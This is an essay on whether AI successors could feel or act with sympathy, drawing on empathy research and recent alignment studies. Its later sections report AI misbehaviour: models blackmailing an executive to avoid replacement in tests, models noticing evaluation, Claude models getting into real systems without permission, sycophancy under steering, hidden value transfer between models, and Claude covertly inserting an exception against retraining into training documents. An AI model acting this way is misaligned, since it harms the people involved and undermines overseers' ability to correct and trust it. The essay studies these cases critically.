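The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that people would treat one another better if they relied less on feeling what others feel. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites another of Batson's experiments, about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old waiting for treatment for a fatal illness. When the researchers asked people to imagine how Sheri felt, about three quarters moved her ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. Only about a third did so when asked to stay objective.

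Bloom recommends compassion instead, meaning caring about people without feeling their pain. He describes how the neuroscientist Tania Singer scanned the brain of Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk. Sharing the suffering of children in a Romanian orphanage soon exhausted Ricard, but he could keep up a warm concern for them without tiring. The two states looked different in the scanner.

This is only somewhat encouraging for the bodiless successor, because Ricard's compassion was still a feeling, and a pleasant one. Bloom gives good reasons to think that concern doesn't require sharing another's feelings, but it's a further step to say that it requires no feeling at all.

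David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, takes nearly the opposite view. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he holds that empathetic intelligence today entails "sharing the sorrows of other sentient beings". He thinks IQ tests don't measure the ability to read other minds, and that a truly superintelligent being would weigh every creature's point of view impartially, including a bumblebee's. He concedes that a partial understanding of other people makes for better torturers, but on his account a torturer hasn't fully understood them.

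He might reason that how bad a pain feels is part of what the pain is, so nobody fully understands it without feeling how bad it is. Since anyone who feels that wants the pain to stop, he might conclude that a mind that fully understood the boy's burn would want it to stop hurting.

However, this mind wants to stop the pain it now feels itself, and it can do that either by helping the boy or by no longer attending to him. Most of the students who thought Elaine was unlike them left when they could. One of Pearce's own examples suggests the same problem. He proposes that parents might give their children mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see a touch also feel it, and he quotes a woman called Alice who can't watch violent films because she feels what she sees. Alice would find it hard to torture someone, but she could also escape the pain of seeing a victim by looking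 away, which wouldn't help the victim.

Pearce could reply that a complete understanding would remove the distinction between the boy's pain and one's own. He suspects that posthumans will give up our ordinary idea of personal identity. If they do, their new view of persons would be the reason they cared, and a mind could understand pain perfectly well without holding that view.

He asks hopefully whether our descendants' empathy will one day consist entirely of sharing each other's joys. But if they had never suffered, by his standard they couldn't fully understand a creature that did, and his argument would give no reason to expect them to care about it.

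Understanding how something works can weaken sympathy for it. People who feel sorry for a robot that keeps bumping into walls may stop when they learn how simple its program is. A successor that understood human brains as thoroughly as we understand that robot might stop feeling sorry for us too. But learning that stress involves adrenaline doesn't make most people care less about a stressed friend.

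### Two verdicts on the successor

Suppose the successor would help a suffering mind even if it lost something by helping and nobody ever found out. On a functional view, the successor has sympathy, because sympathy is any state that makes another's suffering a reason in itself to act, whatever the state is made of and whether or not it feels like anything. On an experiential view, sympathy is a feeling, so a successor that feels nothing has at best a good substitute.

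A paramedic at a bad accident may feel nothing until her shift is over, and nobody concludes that she didn't care about the injured. This case favours the functional view. A defender of the experiential view will answer that she is able to feel for them and probably will later. Suppose we learned that she had never felt anything for anybody, and had saved thousands of people because she decided at twenty that suffering ought to end. Some people would still call her sympathetic, and others would call her conscientious instead.

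What a world of such successors would lack depends on what sufferers want. The boy mainly wants his hand to stop hurting. A dying man may want somebody to be sad that he is dying, and a successor that felt nothing could only pretend to be. But sharing pain adds to the total amount of it. If a billion successors watched the boy burn his hand and each felt 1 percent of his pain, together they would suffer ten million times as much as he did. Someone who valued the wince for what it led to might be glad to lose it.

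Observation could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could repeat Batson's experiment with the successor and give it the easiest possible escape by offering to delete its knowledge of the sufferer. A mind that only wanted to stop an internal distress signal would accept. They could also make helping require a large sacrifice, remove every reward for it, and test whether the successor still recognised distress that looked nothing like a human's. A successor that passed these tests would meet the functional view's requirements for sympathy.

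Whether a successor felt anything would still be an open question, because one that felt sorrow and one that felt nothing might pass every test in the same way. Asking them wouldn't help much. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that today's AI models' reports of their inner experience depend heavily on the setting, so nobody can assume the reports are accurate.

Examining a mind's internal workings gives evidence about whether it has experiences only to people who already accept some theory of consciousness. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in July 2026 that their model, Claude, has a small privileged set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, which they call a global workspace, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. One well-known theory holds that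 a mental state is conscious when it enters a workspace of roughly this kind. Supporters of that theory could take the finding as a sign of experience, but people who reject the theory have no reason to.

### Emotion concepts in a machine

Today's language models have no bodies, yet they often respond to human distress. They are not the far-future successors, but researchers can examine what happens inside them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity and found a typical direction in it, or vector, for each emotion, which let them measure how active each emotion concept was at any point in a conversation.

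In one test, a user says they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was stronger when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, than when it was 1,000. The user wasn't frightened in either version, so the vector reflected the danger rather than the user's mood.

The model also does more than mirror the user's mood. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from somebody about to drive all night after 24 hours without sleep. Emotion vector activations at the end of the message barely correlated with those just before the reply (r = 0.11), while the "loving" vector rose every time.

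Yudkowsky expected artificial minds to understand people from the outside, without using themselves as a model. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude only partly fits this description. It uses almost the same vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking, human or AI, presumably because it learned from human writing. It uses a nearly unrelated set for the emotions of the other party in a conversation, and this set seems to include how the speaker might react to them. So Claude represents its own character's emotions and ours in much the same way, but it can represent somebody's distress without representing its own character as distressed.

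These vectors influence what the model does. In a fictional test, an AI email assistant learns that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him 22 percent of the time. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the figure to 72 percent, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The researchers had to use an early version because the final one was too good at noticing that it was being tested. Anyone who wanted to run Batson's experiment on a clever successor would face the same difficulty.

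The result for "loving" suggests that preserving warmth may not preserve sympathy. Strengthening that vector made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was now scared to paint any. By default, the model politely explained why the matches were probably coincidences. With the "loving" vector strengthened, it gave a reply that sounds kinder but is worse for the user, calling the paintings a profound gift and asking what the user would love to paint next.

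Sofroniew's team call these states "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply subjective experience. On the functional view, sympathy requires a state with the right effects, whether or not it is experienced, and this warmth didn't have those effects.

### Sounding kind and acting on it

Much of the research on empathy in AI measures how kind a reply sounds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic, whatever they contain. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) reports that giving models a persona changed their empathy scores a great deal, but only about 3 percent of the change inside the model lay along the directions the researchers had linked to empathy.

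Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked for something closer to concern: willingness to do a task less efficiently to meet a human need. He found a direction for it in three small models, including an "uncensored" one without the usual safety training. In one of them, the strength of this direction correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.71, which accounts for about half the variation. Steering the uncensored model towards empathy worked 94 percent of the time, but steering it the other way produced empty replies and bits of code. A researcher could therefore use the direction to identify what a model represented fairly well, but could predict its behaviour less reliably.

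A model may also lose its trained character just when somebody needs it. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out of…* describes an experiment in which three openly available models stayed in character while helping with code, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and sometimes began to reinforce delusions. Limiting the drift cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent.

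Anthropic has also seen gaps between its models' words and actions outside the laboratory. In 2026, Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during security tests that were meant to stay isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that speaks gently to a grieving user could have the same weakness, so the most important tests are those in which caring conflicts with something else the model is trying to do.

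### Teaching a machine to care

Anthropic has tried to give Claude values by describing them at length. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character the company wants Claude to have, including care for the people it talks to and for everyone its actions affect. Joe Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, also wrote about whether anybody may shape other minds in this way. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the constitution's central hope, that Claude will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", and notes that it puts ethical practice ahead of theory. Amanda Askell, the other lead author, told W Magazine (*Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*) that people should teach models to be good the way they teach one another.

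However, Anthropic puts being "broadly safe", which means not undermining human oversight of AI, ahead of being "broadly ethical". It says this is mainly because its attempt to give Claude good values might fail. If Claude's concern for somebody conflicted with legitimate oversight, Anthropic would for now want oversight to take priority.

Anthropic's constitution seems to have had some effect. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers turned it into 205 rules and found that newer Claude models broke far fewer of them than older ones, though some models still made up data.

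In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It chose the harmful action 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent.

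The researchers then added the AI's ethical reasons to the examples without changing its behaviour in them, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. More surprisingly, a much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though in these a human user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This set had about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), roughly a twenty-eighth as many as the largest set of direct examples. The model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of behaviour. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the rate went back up to 19 percent.

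Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that an instilled value can survive further training.

These results are limited evidence of sympathy, because the tests measure whether a model avoids wrongdoing, and a model could refuse to blackmail people without caring how they feel. The character was also inconsistent in places. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models also gave different answers about what they believed and what "Claude" believes, as if Claude's values were someone else's.

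OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success in shaping a model's values with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behavior made the model worse in situations like those they described, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that documents alone are an unreliable way to pass on a value.

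Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also writes from inside Anthropic and is less hopeful than his colleagues were in May. He says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so it is getting harder to tell from a model's writing why it helped somebody. So developers can make some good behaviour extend well beyond what was trained, but they can't yet predict which behaviour will.

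### Caring about whoever is connected to you

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, would rather not rely on training an AI to be kind. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an AI should treat people's wellbeing as part of its own interest. He regards an AI's identity as a pattern of information that other beings can carry to different degrees. An AI with the pattern u would try to maximise

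S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is how well being i is doing and c(i), between 0 and 1, is how much of the pattern i carries. An egoist gives everyone else a c of 0, and a utilitarian gives every sentient creature a c of 1. Hendrycks wants something between the two, and thinks people could earn a place in an AI's concern by building up a shared history with it.

This is more than a farmer's care for his crop, since the other being's wellbeing counts directly. It also resembles Cialdini's explanation of Batson's experiments. But it would leave out the people who most need sympathy, because a stranger in distress shares no history with the AI and would count for almost nothing.

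Hendrycks's simplified version also has an odd consequence, because it gives everyone who carries a piece of the pattern an equal share of the credit for it. If only an AI and one old woman remember their conversations, she gets half the credit for those memories. If the AI then makes eight more copies of itself, her share falls to a tenth. The AI would care about her a fifth as much on account of those memories, though nothing about her had changed. The mother's concern for her son, by contrast, wouldn't fall if she wrote down a good memory of him.

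### From one model to its successor

AI models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, so their values can already pass from one to the next. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can happen without anyone noticing, and called it subliminal learning. For instance, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it produce only lists of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on those lists. The student often came to prefer owls too, though the data never mentioned them. This worked only when the teacher and student started as the same model.

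Later researchers have confirmed most of this but not the last part. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of the students showed more of the preference than any control did, and among those the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both random starting point and the order of training data, the share fell to 19 percent and the typical gain to 0.8 points. Some preferences transferred even between different designs, but only weakly.

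*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for dogs did not transfer between two model families. After training on numbers generated by a model that favored dogs, a model from the other family chose dogs 5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent before the training.

Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and that it depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers when the conversation opened with the same instruction as in training, but in only 13 percent without any instruction.

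Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, disagree about the cause. They too found a large difference between methods. A student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, while a fully trained one did so 3 percent of the time. But other ways of restricting how much a model can change had a similar effect, and so did giving it more data. Tang and colleagues got some transfer with full training as well.

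A liking for owls is very different from sympathy, and nobody has shown that concern for others can be passed on this way. If it can, a line of closely related models might keep it, along with any flaws in it, without anyone teaching it to them. But the hidden channel would be weakest when one kind of mind hands over to another, which is when people most want continuity. A value would probably have to pass between different kinds of minds openly, through examples and reasons that the new mind can learn from in its own way.

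Models have begun to do some of that open teaching themselves. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, working on its own, trained other models to behave better. It improved their scores on tests for all ten kinds of failure the company chose, including deception and sycophancy, without making them less capable. Still, the tests detect particular faults, and a model could pass them all without caring about anyone.

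A teacher may also teach something that nobody asked for. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would make another model willing to accept correction and retraining, even in extreme cases. Claude quietly added an exception that let a model refuse to make a change itself if the change seemed abhorrent to it. After training on the documents, the other model never consented to objectionable retraining. When Lundqvist pressed it, Claude said it had added the clause itself, its notes gave no reason, and it had probably copied a common idea. This is a single anecdote, and the addition might have been a careless mistake. Many people would be glad to see a successor refuse to do something abhorrent, but Lundqvist had asked for the opposite.
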